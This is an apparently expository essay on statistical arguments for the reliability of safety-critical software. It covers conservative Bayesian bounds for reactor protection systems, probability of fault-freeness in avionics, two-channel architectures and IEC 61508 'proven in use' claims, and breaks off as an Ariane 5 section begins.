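Many priors fit this statement. CBI reports the highest mean that any of them allows. Before any testing, the worst prior moves all the belief below y up to y itself, and all the belief above y up to 1, where the system fails every time. The mean is then

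y(1 - a) + a

An assessor who is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10^-4 has y = 10^-4 and a = 0.1, which gives a worst-case mean of 0.10009. Nearly all of this comes from the 10% doubt, because the assessor's statement does not exclude a system that fails on every demand. To reach a mean of 10^-3 without any testing, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that the pfd is at most 10^-4. Being "reasonably confident" is therefore not enough on its own to justify the informal argument.

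A failure-free test changes the result quickly. A system with a pfd of 1 could not pass even one demand, so the worst prior has to put the doubt somewhere else. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still needs only two points, with 1 - a at y and a at some higher value z. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem multiplies the belief at each point by the chance that such a system would have passed, which gives a posterior mean of

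[y(1 - y)^n (1 - a) + z(1 - z)^n a] / [(1 - y)^n (1 - a) + (1 - z)^n a]

The worst z is the value that makes this largest. A system with a high z would almost certainly have failed the test, while one with z just above y would probably have passed but would be hardly any worse than claimed, so the maximum lies in between.

After 4,602 demands, the worst z in the example is about 3.3 × 10^-4. A system with a pfd of y = 10^-4 had a 63% chance of passing the test, and one with a pfd of z had a 22% chance. Multiplying these by the prior beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.568 and 0.022, so the posterior belief is about 96.2% at y and 3.8% at z. The mean is 0.962 × 10^-4 plus 0.038 × 3.3 × 10^-4, or about 1.09 × 10^-4. The same calculation gives the following results for tests of other lengths.

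| Failure-free demands | Worst z | Bound on the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 3.8 × 10^-3 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.9 × 10^-4 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 1.4 × 10^-4 |
| 4,602 | 3.3 × 10^-4 | 1.09 × 10^-4 |
| 46,050 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.01 × 10^-4 |

Except for very short tests, the bound in this example is close to y + 0.039/n. It approaches 10^-4 as the test gets longer but never falls below it, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of y and z, and z is never smaller than y. Testing can shift probability between these two points but not to a pfd below y, because the worst prior put none there. The assessor's statement allows this prior because it said only that the pfd was probably at most y, and a pfd of exactly y satisfies that.

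### Is the bound too pessimistic?

Bishop and colleagues themselves think a real expert would find this floor too cautious. After a million failure-free demands, most people would believe that the pfd was well below 10^-4, whatever they had said at the start. If the plant needs a pfd below y, the method also cannot support that claim, however much testing is done.

They answer that the assessor has to state a further belief. This could be a 20% belief that the pfd is below 10^-5, which would lower the floor to 10^-5, although it may take a very long test to get near it. But experts are poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues expect them to be more comfortable giving a probability that the system contains no faults at all, which removes the floor.

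The method is conservative, but it sometimes needs little testing because the assessor starts with a strong belief. In the example, 44 failure-free demands are enough to bring the bound below 10^-3, whereas a uniform prior needs 998 to bring the posterior mean down to that level. The difference comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no higher than 10^-4. Reaching that confidence by classical testing alone would take about 23,000 failure-free demands.

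The experts at Sizewell B could not agree on how much confidence to place in a figure of 10^-4, so the objection that nobody can justify such a belief is serious. A partial answer is that two numbers are easier to defend than a complete prior. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs the same two numbers and many more, which the analyst often supplies by choosing a convenient formula for the prior.

After a long test, the bound depends much more on y than on the assessor's initial doubt. With 4,602 failure-free demands, a doubt of 1% gives a bound of about 1.01 × 10^-4 and a doubt of 50% gives 1.6 × 10^-4, so a rough judgement of the doubt is good enough. But if the assessor can defend only y = 10^-3, the bound is ten times higher and further testing barely improves it. Assessors should therefore put most of their effort into justifying y, and CBI doesn't help with that.

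### Searching a collection of priors

The posterior mean is the probability of failure on a single demand. An operator may instead want the probability that the system will handle the next m demands, perhaps all those it will face in its lifetime. Bishop and colleagues point out that this needs a new calculation, because a different prior may then be the worst one. Treating the bound as the true pfd gives a cautious answer, but not the exact worst case. The difference can be small. In the example, after 4,602 failure-free demands, this shortcut gives an 89.7% chance of surviving another 1,000, and the exact worst case is 89.8%.

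Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution to the problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and assigns each a probability. Every prior that matches these probabilities defines a Bayesian inference problem, and the aim is to find the lowest probability of future success in the collection. The test record may include failures.

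The collection is infinite, but Salako and Muhammad show that the search only requires choosing one point in each interval. If the record contains no failures, one value of the pfd acts as an attractor, and the belief in each interval sits at the point closest to that value. The two-point prior with y and z has the same pattern. A computer can find the attractor by repeated approximation, which converged quickly in all the cases they checked.

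Salako and Muhammad also calculate how many more failure-free demands are needed when the assessor specifies only part of the prior. Suppose the assessor wants a 99% chance that the system will handle its next 46 demands. Under the full uniform prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, and above 10^-4, the required number rises to 46,861.

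The increase is so large because the three facts allow 99.99% of the belief to lie at any pfd above 10^-4. The uniform prior spreads that belief over values up to 1, so a fairly short test eliminates most of it. The worst prior puts all of it at a pfd of about 2.4 × 10^-4, where the chance of surviving 46 demands is 98.9%, just short of the target. Shifting enough belief to lower values then takes a very long test.

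If the assessor has given probabilities for only two intervals, a single failure can reduce the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many demands the system handled correctly. The worst prior puts all the belief in the lower interval at a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Only the belief in the upper interval remains, and the pfd there can be close to 1. To avoid this, the assessor needs at least three intervals, which requires evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

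Salako and Muhammad consider it misguided to call a result of zero too conservative. In their view, it correctly shows that the stated beliefs and the record together do not exclude a very bad system. They also point out that CBI's caution depends on what the assessor states. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer for a fully specified prior. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but in practice the assessor can get a less pessimistic answer only by finding evidence for more detailed beliefs. Salako and Muhammad accept that it is still unclear how best to obtain such beliefs from experts, and suggest letting assessors give ranges instead of exact probabilities.

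This form of CBI treats the prior conservatively but not the model of testing, which assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative results.

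## Airliner software argued to contain no dangerous faults

Airliners have far fewer accidents than testing their software before service could have shown. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) supposes that every critical system on an airliner fails catastrophically at a rate of 10^-4 per hour, which is roughly what such testing can support. With 100 of these systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error. Even if software had caused all 40, each system would have caused an average of only about 8 × 10^-9 accidents per hour.

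*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that Airbus flight control systems had apparently had no critical failure where differently written software provided a backup. By 2014 the A320 family had made over 62 million flights, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). If none of those flights had a critical software failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of such a failure is about 5 × 10^-8 per flight.

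This evidence arrived only after the authorities had let the aircraft fly. If their trust was rational, it must have had some other basis.

### A claim that does not weaken with time

The avionics standard DO-178 sets no failure rate for software and instead lists objectives for developers to meet. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, finds the link between the objectives and failure rates puzzling. In the edition then in force, software whose failure could be catastrophic had to meet 66 objectives and was associated with a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. Software one level down had to meet 65 and was associated with a rate of about 10^-7. The main difference was that the higher level had a stricter rule about which combinations of conditions in the code the tests must exercise. It is hard to see why that rule would make the failure rate a hundred times lower.

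Rushby and his co-authors argue that the extra work makes an assessor more confident of a single fixed claim, that the software contains no fault able to cause the failure in question. In their view, it does not directly support a lower failure rate. The assessor's probability that the claim is true is the probability of fault-freeness, q. Faults here include mistakes in the requirements as well as in the code, because either can cause an accident.

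Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, work out what such a claim is worth. If faulty software would fail on each demand with probability p, the chance of surviving t demands is

q + (1 - q)(1 - p)^t

The second term shrinks as t grows, but the first does not, so the chance never falls below q. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor would otherwise have to show a pfd of about 10^-5. A 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance for 10,000 demands or 10 billion. It also still holds if the operational profile changes, as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same.

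Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence that the software has no faults would be enough to satisfy the aviation rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the life of a fleet. But they doubt that anyone would accept this confidence alone. If the remaining 10% chance of a fault included the possibility of failure on one flight in a hundred, the public would reasonably object. So the assessor also needs evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it contained a fault, and a record of failure-free operation can provide some of that evidence.

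### The worst case after a clean record

Treat each flight as a demand, and suppose that the software has completed n flights without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it will complete t more is

(q + (1 - q)(1 - p)^(n+t)) / (q + (1 - q)(1 - p)^n)

Strigini and Povyakalo apply conservative Bayesian inference, using the p that makes the result lowest. They prove that a single value is enough, because no spread of belief over several values gives a lower result. Any such spread can be replaced by the one p whose chance of surviving the first n flights equals the spread's average. This replacement leaves the denominator unchanged and cannot raise the chance of surviving all n + t flights.

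As in the reactor calculation, the worst value lies between the extremes. When t = n, the minimum has a simple form. Let x stand for (1 - p)^n, the chance that faulty software would have produced the clean record. The expression becomes

(q + (1 - q)x^2) / (q + (1 - q)x)

Setting its derivative to zero gives x = √q/(1 + √q), and the minimum is 2√q/(1 + √q). With q = 0.9, x is 0.487 and the minimum is 0.974. In this worst case, the record raises the probability that the software is fault-free from 90% to 94.9%. The remaining 5.1% is the probability that it is faulty, in which case it has a 48.7% chance of surviving another n flights. The overall chance of surviving them is therefore 0.949 + 0.051 × 0.487 = 0.974.

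The table gives the worst case for other values, assuming n is large. The last column uses the ignorance prior, which assigns zero probability to the software being fault-free.

| Future flights | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | Ignorance prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| n | 0.83 | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| 10n | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.993 | 0.09 |
| 100n | 0.52 | 0.905 | 0.991 | 0.01 |

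The record of failure-free operation helps most when the future period is no longer than the past one. If the future period is a hundred times as long as the record, nearly all the assurance comes from q, and so from whatever evidence supports q.

Strigini and Povyakalo show that it is very optimistic to avoid the search for a worst p by spreading the remaining belief evenly between 0 and 1, because a few clean flights then rule out most of the faulty software this assumption allows for. With q = 0.9 and 1,000 clean flights, the even spread gives a risk of about 0.01% of a failure in the next 10,000 flights, compared with 7% in the worst case.

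A cautious estimate of the probability that the software is fault-free would be lower than the 94.9% above. If faulty software had a very small p, it would almost certainly have produced the same record, and the probability would have stayed close to 90%.

An aircraft type may make 10^8 or 10^9 flights in its lifetime, but flight tests before certification provide only about a thousand. Rushby and colleagues think certification still makes sense as a series of shorter predictions. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months are free of failures, they support a prediction for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They call this the first scientific explanation of how certification works in practice.

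The first step, from test flights to fleet service, is the hardest to justify. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 flights in its first six months, after 1,000 test flights. With q = 0.9, the worst-case risk that the software causes a catastrophe in those six months is about 7%. With q = 0.99, it is 0.7%. An assessor who wants early passengers to be safe therefore needs a q much closer to 1 than 0.9, or separate evidence that p is small.

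### Where the probability could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for q. One is the developer's history. If the same organisation has used the same process on similar products, and all of them proved fault-free, the next may be too. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records gives q as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, so eight such products would support a q of 0.9, and 98 would support 0.99.

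The other source is an estimate of how many faults verification leaves behind. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, describe a "barrier model" in which each phase of development creates or detects faults. For illustration, suppose a program of this kind has ten faults on average before verification, and verification finds 99% of them. On average, 0.1 faults remain. If faults occur and escape detection independently, the chance that none remains is e^(-0.1), or about 90%.

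Both methods assume that somebody once knew exactly how many faults a product had, which nobody can know. Strigini and Povyakalo reply that a product with a long service life that has passed strict scrutiny very probably has a pfd of zero or close to it. They would assign that probability to a small positive pfd instead of to zero. If that pfd were 10^-9 per flight, for example, ten million flights would lower the predicted chance of survival by only about 1%.

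However, a service record cannot establish so small a value. The A320's 62 million flights, if all were free of critical software failures, support only the bound of about 5 × 10^-8. Software that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of surviving another 62 million flights. Moving from "very reliable" to "as good as fault-free" still depends on judgement about the development process. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) later addressed how to base such claims on the operating experience of similar systems.

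Little is known about how often software that meets the standards is fault-free. Bishop sees very little empirical evidence that compliance delivers even the failure rates that some standards associate with it. In 2014, Rushby and colleagues were still only proposing experiments. They wanted to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives address. They also wanted to count how many such systems had never failed in service. They acknowledged that the first method measures opinion and that the second cannot distinguish a fault-free system from one whose fault has yet to cause a failure.

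Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, may give stronger grounds. Rushby thinks that an assessor could reach a probability of imperfection, 1 - q, of about 10^-4 for a small, simple program. He worries most that the formal specification might not mean what its writers intended, then that the proof might have gaps, and least that the proving software might be wrong. He suggests a probability of about 10^-4 for each of the first two and 10^-5 for the third, which add up to about twice his overall figure. These numbers are one expert's judgements, which he offers for debate.

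Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Strigini and Povyakalo expect the method to be most useful, for now, to organisations that keep good records of their own products.

### Software that did what its requirements said

Rushby's estimate leaves out the risk that the requirements are wrong. He argues that the requirements for a small safety program come directly from the safety case for the whole system, so a mistake in them would undermine much more than the software. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a claim about accidents has to cover wrong requirements, which he also thinks are the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. If an assessor is only 95% sure that the requirements are right, q cannot exceed 0.95, however good the proof.

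Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 in which two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge. That computer gave the right commands but had a defect that prevented it from sending them. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to ignore its signal unless both pump computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which had entered the requirements of more than one component.

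Another case is an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. Littlewood and Rushby attribute it to a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in the data on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This part of the software had no differently designed backup.

In the most serious case, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor. The function was designed to act on a single sensor, so checking the code against its specification would not have exposed the danger.

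More testing offers limited protection if the tests come from the same specification, since, as Bishop points out, they omit the same features of the real world. Flights in ordinary service can reveal such mistakes, but they also expose passengers to them. A single failure ends the claim, because it reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic. When software with a reputation for being faultless fails, engineers normally withdraw and repair it, or show that the cause lay elsewhere or that the fault is rare enough to tolerate.

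### A simple channel beside a complex one

An estimate of the probability that a program has no faults is easier to defend when the program is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby apply this idea to a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident, as at Sizewell B. Channel A is complex and will eventually fail, so the assessor estimates its probability of failure on demand, pA. Channel B is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", so the assessor estimates the probability that it is not perfect, pB.

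They then assume that if B has any fault at all, it fails every time A does. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

B either had a fault before the demand arrived or did not, so once pA and pB are known, a failure of A on a particular demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect. This allows pA and pB to be multiplied. Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands.

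In practice the assessor knows neither number, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could make both worse than they appear. Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability C to causes that would defeat both channels. With C = 10^-5, pA = 10^-3 and pB = 10^-2, the total is 10^-5 + 10^-3 × 10^-2, or about 2 × 10^-5. Half of this total comes from C, so even flawless channels would only halve it. They admit that this may make the approach inadequate for ultra-high reliability, unless an assessor can justify a much smaller C.

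A method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo does not need the assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that pB is below 10^-4 can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-8. The result does not limit how badly the system might perform if the remaining 15% doubt is justified.

An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down like a reactor, so the simple channel acts as a monitor, raising an alarm when the complex channel behaves dangerously so that another system can take over. Aviation guidelines already allow the most critical functions to combine a monitor developed to the highest level with a main channel developed two levels lower. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the result to continuously running systems such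 as fly-by-wire, where a failure may consist of finishing a calculation too late. They multiply the main channel's rate of missed deadlines by the probability that the simple channel could ever miss one. The result holds only if the deadlines are right, because both channels could meet a deadline that is too lax for stable flight.

A monitor can also do harm by raising a false alarm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as its requirements specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

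Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, questions the assumption that an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does. This implies that B is either perfect or no more reliable than A. The assessor has to rule out an imperfect B that is more reliable than A, which is strange for a channel that engineers have deliberately kept simple. Popov accepts that the assumption is conservative before any testing, but doubts that it is plausible.

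The assumption also causes problems when a test produces failures. Suppose that A fails on a demand and B handles it correctly. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so the assessor must conclude with certainty from this one demand that B is perfect and the system will never fail, even though the assumption was meant to be pessimistic. Popov shows that it remains pessimistic after a test in which neither channel fails.

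He also criticises assessors who record only whether the whole system failed. If B fails while A works, the system record shows no failure, but B's failure disproves the claim that B is perfect. Assessors who use the two-channel result should therefore record each channel's failures and abandon the multiplication once either channel has failed.

### Limiting accidents by repairing faults

Bishop does not try to show that the software is free of faults or that it seldom fails. His argument is that engineers investigate each dangerous failure and may then remove the fault from the whole fleet. If each attempt succeeds with probability f, independently of earlier attempts, a single fault causes 1/f failures on average before it is gone. With N faults, and a probability a that a dangerous failure leads to an accident,

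expected accidents over the life of the fleet ≤ N × a/f

The failure rate does not appear in the formula. A fault that causes failures less often takes longer to find, but engineers still need the same average number of failures to remove it.

Bishop's example has one dangerous fault. Engineers have only a one in ten chance of removing it after each failure, because they have to reconstruct events from flight recordings. Only one failure in a thousand leads to an accident, because the aircraft has standby systems and pilots who can intervene. That gives an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet.

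This assumes that the fleet stays on the ground during each repair. If it keeps flying, the failure rate matters again. Bishop takes a rate of 10^-4 per hour and a fleet that grows by ten units a month, each in use 60% of the time. If each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. He divides this by 1.6 × 10^7 flight hours to get 1.3 × 10^-9 accidents per hour, compared with 10^-7 without repairs. His formula for fleet growth seems to give only about half as many hours over his five-year period, which would make the rate with repairs about 2.7 × 10^-9.

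The argument has an advantage over fault-freeness: it can cover mistakes in the specification if N includes an allowance for them. But N needs evidence, as q does, and Bishop assumes it is one on the grounds that developers test and analyse critical software thoroughly. He also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. The result depends even more on most failures being survivable. If every failure caused a crash, the same example would predict ten crashes.

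The 737 MAX shows how the assumption about repair can fail. Airlines kept flying the aircraft after the first crash while Boeing worked on a software change, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Bishop says regulators do not currently accept this kind of argument. It bounds the average risk over the life of the fleet, but the first passengers may face a much higher risk. He thinks it might be more acceptable as support for a claim that the critical software has no faults. If an assessor gives that claim a probability of 0.9, and expects 0.021 accidents if it is false, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is about 0.002.

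## Existing software accepted because it has worked before

Companies often want to use existing software in a new safety-critical product. If it has run for years without failing, they may argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation shows it to be reliable enough. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives a good reason to take such claims seriously. A colleague of Ladkin's works for a company whose sensors have had no software failures in decades. The company designed them before the current edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software, so it did not follow that edition's development rules. To sell the sensors for a new safety-critical use, it would nominally have to rewrite the software, replacing a program that has run for decades without failure with one that might contain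 new faults.

Suppliers have cited past operation to justify using software in very demanding applications. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls reviewing one such claim for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner wanted to put their software into new American power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

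### The Annex D table

Under the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61508, each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates, and software involved in the function has the same level as the function. The standard controls software mainly through rules on how to develop it, and does not require anyone to demonstrate its failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few cases in which a developer has given assessors an adequate one.

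Annex D of the standard's Part 7 offers a statistical method for existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table of how much failure-free operation each level requires.

| SIL | Pfd | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Failures per hour | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 |
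| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 3 × 10^4 | 4.6 × 10^4 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3 × 10^3 | 4.6 × 10^3 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 3 × 10^2 | 4.6 × 10^2 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^6 |

Daniels and Tudor give the last figure in the bottom row as 4.6 × 10^5. That must be an error, because 99% confidence cannot require fewer hours than 95%. The table above uses the figure that fits the pattern.

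Each entry is the number of failure-free hours needed to support the strictest rate in its row. At SIL 3, for example, 3 × 10^8 failure-free hours support a rate of 10^-8 per hour at 95% confidence, although any rate below 10^-7 would meet the requirement. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper limit of each range, so they require a tenth as many hours.

The choice of table can decide whether a claim succeeds. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system with about 10^8 failure-free hours. At 99% confidence, that is more than twice what their own table requires, but less than a quarter of what Annex D requires. Their table makes better statistical sense. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) point out that a user cares whether the failure probability is below the upper limit,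 not whether it is above the lower one.

The table is in Annex D of the standard's second edition. IEC (2010) labels the annex "informative", meaning that it is advice, not a requirement. In a 2016 talk on his paper with Littlewood, Ladkin said that the annex had not changed since 1997. A draft revision of Part 7, IEC (2025), has been through the comment stage for national bodies. In April 2026 a standards catalogue still listed it as unpublished, with a publication date of 7 September 2026.

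### What half a million hours support

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical software, claims that nearly 500,000 hours without a failure may give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without one. The record supports a weaker conclusion. About 460,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10^-5 per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours on average. Software that fails at exactly that rate has only a 37% chance (e^-1) of running for another 100,000 hours without a failure.

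The true rate may be much lower than the bound, so 37% is pessimistic. Under a uniform prior, the chance of another 100,000 hours without failure is 460,000/560,000, or about 82%. Raising it to 99% would take 9.9 million failure-free hours. In classical terms, 99% confidence that the software has at least a 99% chance of lasting 100,000 hours requires showing a failure rate of no more than about 10^-7 per hour. That takes about 46 million failure-free hours, a hundred times the original record.

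### Conditions on the record

Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers just want to put their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. He and Littlewood think this generally won't work, because the operating record must first meet the conditions behind the zero-failure bound. Among other things, the software's version and function must be the same, its inputs must be representative, and all failures must have been reported.

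*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example in which a supplier has sold 100 temperature sensors that run version 1.4 of its software. In a year, the sensors have together run for just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, enough to support the SIL 1 limit of 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour at 99% confidence.

The supplier then has to replace one of the sensor's chips with a newer model, and checks carefully that it behaves like the old one. A new customer installs the sensor in a plant that runs at extreme temperatures for a few hours every day. Earlier customers' plants reached such temperatures only when something had gone wrong, and the operators then shut the plant down, which restarted the software.

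In the new plant, the new chips report errors more often, sometimes four at once. The third time four errors arrive at once, the software runs out of space to log them and crashes. This happens about once every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows about one failure in eleven years.

The supplier had designed the sensor for these temperatures, so an assessor could reasonably have called the two uses "sufficiently similar", which is all the standard required. Ladkin's stricter condition, that the input distributions be identical, would have ruled out the claim. The example also shows why complete failure reporting is hard to guarantee, since a logging program may not record its own crash.

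Repairing the software creates version 1.5, and the count of hours starts again. Suppose this version also runs for half a million hours without failing, in plants like the new one. The supplier can again claim SIL 1, but a customer who requires SIL 2 needs evidence of a rate below 10^-6. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three million failure-free hours, so the 100 sensors would have to run for almost three more years.

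In Ladkin's story, the customer buys from a competitor who keeps poorer records but followed the standard's development rules. The story is a fair criticism of the standard, because the supplier with better evidence about its software loses the sale.

The software must also have exercised the function in question during those hours. Ladkin notes that three hours of operation might contain no trials of a function, or one, or 500. Suppose a controller has run for a million hours, but its emergency shut-off has had to act only once every 10,000 hours. The record then contains about 100 demands, which support a pfd of 0.03 at 95% confidence. That is enough only for SIL 1, even by Ladkin and Littlewood's more lenient table.

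Software that stores earlier inputs can still meet the conditions. A controller that reacts when a temperature rises too fast must store past readings. Ladkin and Littlewood divide the controller into one part that calculates the rate of rise and another that responds to that rate. The second part needs no memory of earlier demands, so an assessor can treat its demands as independent trials.

An operating system is a much harder case, although Annex D describes its approach as particularly appropriate for such software. Ladkin and Littlewood treat each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial, and everything the system receives during that run as a single input. Hardly any of these long sequences will occur twice. They conclude that the new use would have to reproduce exactly the sequences in the old record, and they cannot see how anyone could show this, a task Ladkin calls "close to infeasible".

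This is stricter than the statistics require. Past and future runs must come from the same distribution, but individual runs need not recur. Random tests of a reactor protection system rarely repeat exactly either. The supplier of an operating system would still struggle to show that the distribution is the same, because it depends on the programs each customer runs.

In a mailing-list contribution, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Bishop points out that the estimated failure rate becomes much less sensitive to a change of profile if testers deliberately cover the program evenly. Ordinary operation does not cover the program evenly, but a record from several different kinds of use comes a little closer to doing so.

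### Whether software failures can count as random

Daniels and Tudor think the statistical approach is wrong for most software, partly because software does not wear out as mechanical parts do. Tudor (2015) had already told Littlewood, in the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, that software either works in its context of use or does not. The random arrival of inputs is enough to answer both points.

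Daniels and Tudor make a stronger objection to the assumption that the probability of success is the same every time the software runs. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter on each run. It works 65,535 times in a row, then gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor say that in both cases the record before the failure would have given high confidence that the software was correct.

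The zero-failure bound supports a much more modest claim. At 95% confidence, 65,535 successes support a failure probability of at most 4.6 × 10^-5 per run. The first program actually fails about once in 65,536 runs, or 1.5 × 10^-5 per run. For the second program, the bound is 8.6 × 10^-5 per hour, and the actual rate is one failure in four years, or about 2.9 × 10^-5 per hour. Both bounds are correct as long-run averages, but neither indicates when a failure is about to happen.

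The leap-year example is more misleading when many copies are running. A thousand copies would accumulate 35 million hours over the same four years and appear to support a rate of 8.6 × 10^-8 per hour. The true rate is more than 300 times higher, and all thousand copies would fail on the same day. Their hours are not independent evidence because every copy has run through the same dates.

Ladkin replies that no valid method would give confidence here, since the date is an input and all future dates lie outside the observed profile. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake not to sample all the dates on which the software will be used. For the counter, Ladkin proposes resetting the memory before each trial. An assessor can avoid both errors in these ways, but only if they know that the date or the counter matters. Ladkin accepts that unrecognised inputs are a problem in practice,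 often because developers use library functions without analysing them.

Daniels and Tudor also argue that running a million copies for one hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials of one copy and one trial each of a million copies. He is right if the software returns to the same state before every trial. For software that keeps running and accumulates data, Daniels and Tudor have the better argument. A thousand controllers that restart every day would accumulate 8.76 million hours of operation in a year, but none of those hours would show how the software behaves in its 25th hour without a restart.

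They also object that faults cluster. They cite a study that found no known defects in about 80% of the components of a mathematical software library, so finding one fault in a component makes others there more likely. Ladkin does not see what this has to do with the statistical model. Clustering has little bearing on a record without failures, but it is a good reason to distrust a component after its first failure.

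Littlewood and Strigini concede that the simple model does not suit every system, and say that researchers have developed more general models for cases where the failure probability varies. They still defend the simple model for reactor protection systems. Daniels and Tudor, in turn, accept that it may work for a simple safety interlock with no memory. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often the model's conditions hold than about individual systems.

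Daniels and Tudor instead recommend formal methods and better requirements, and point to nearly 30 years of experience with the avionics standard DO-178B and its successor. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that met the standard but implemented its requirements incorrectly. Littlewood and Strigini respond that this is a statistical argument without the numbers. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems met the 10^-9 target and that they did so because they followed the standard.

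Neither side would accept a supplier's figure for operating hours without question. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should look up a number in Annex D and assume it applies to their software.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. In a report the following month, an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement and orientation for the main flight computer. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

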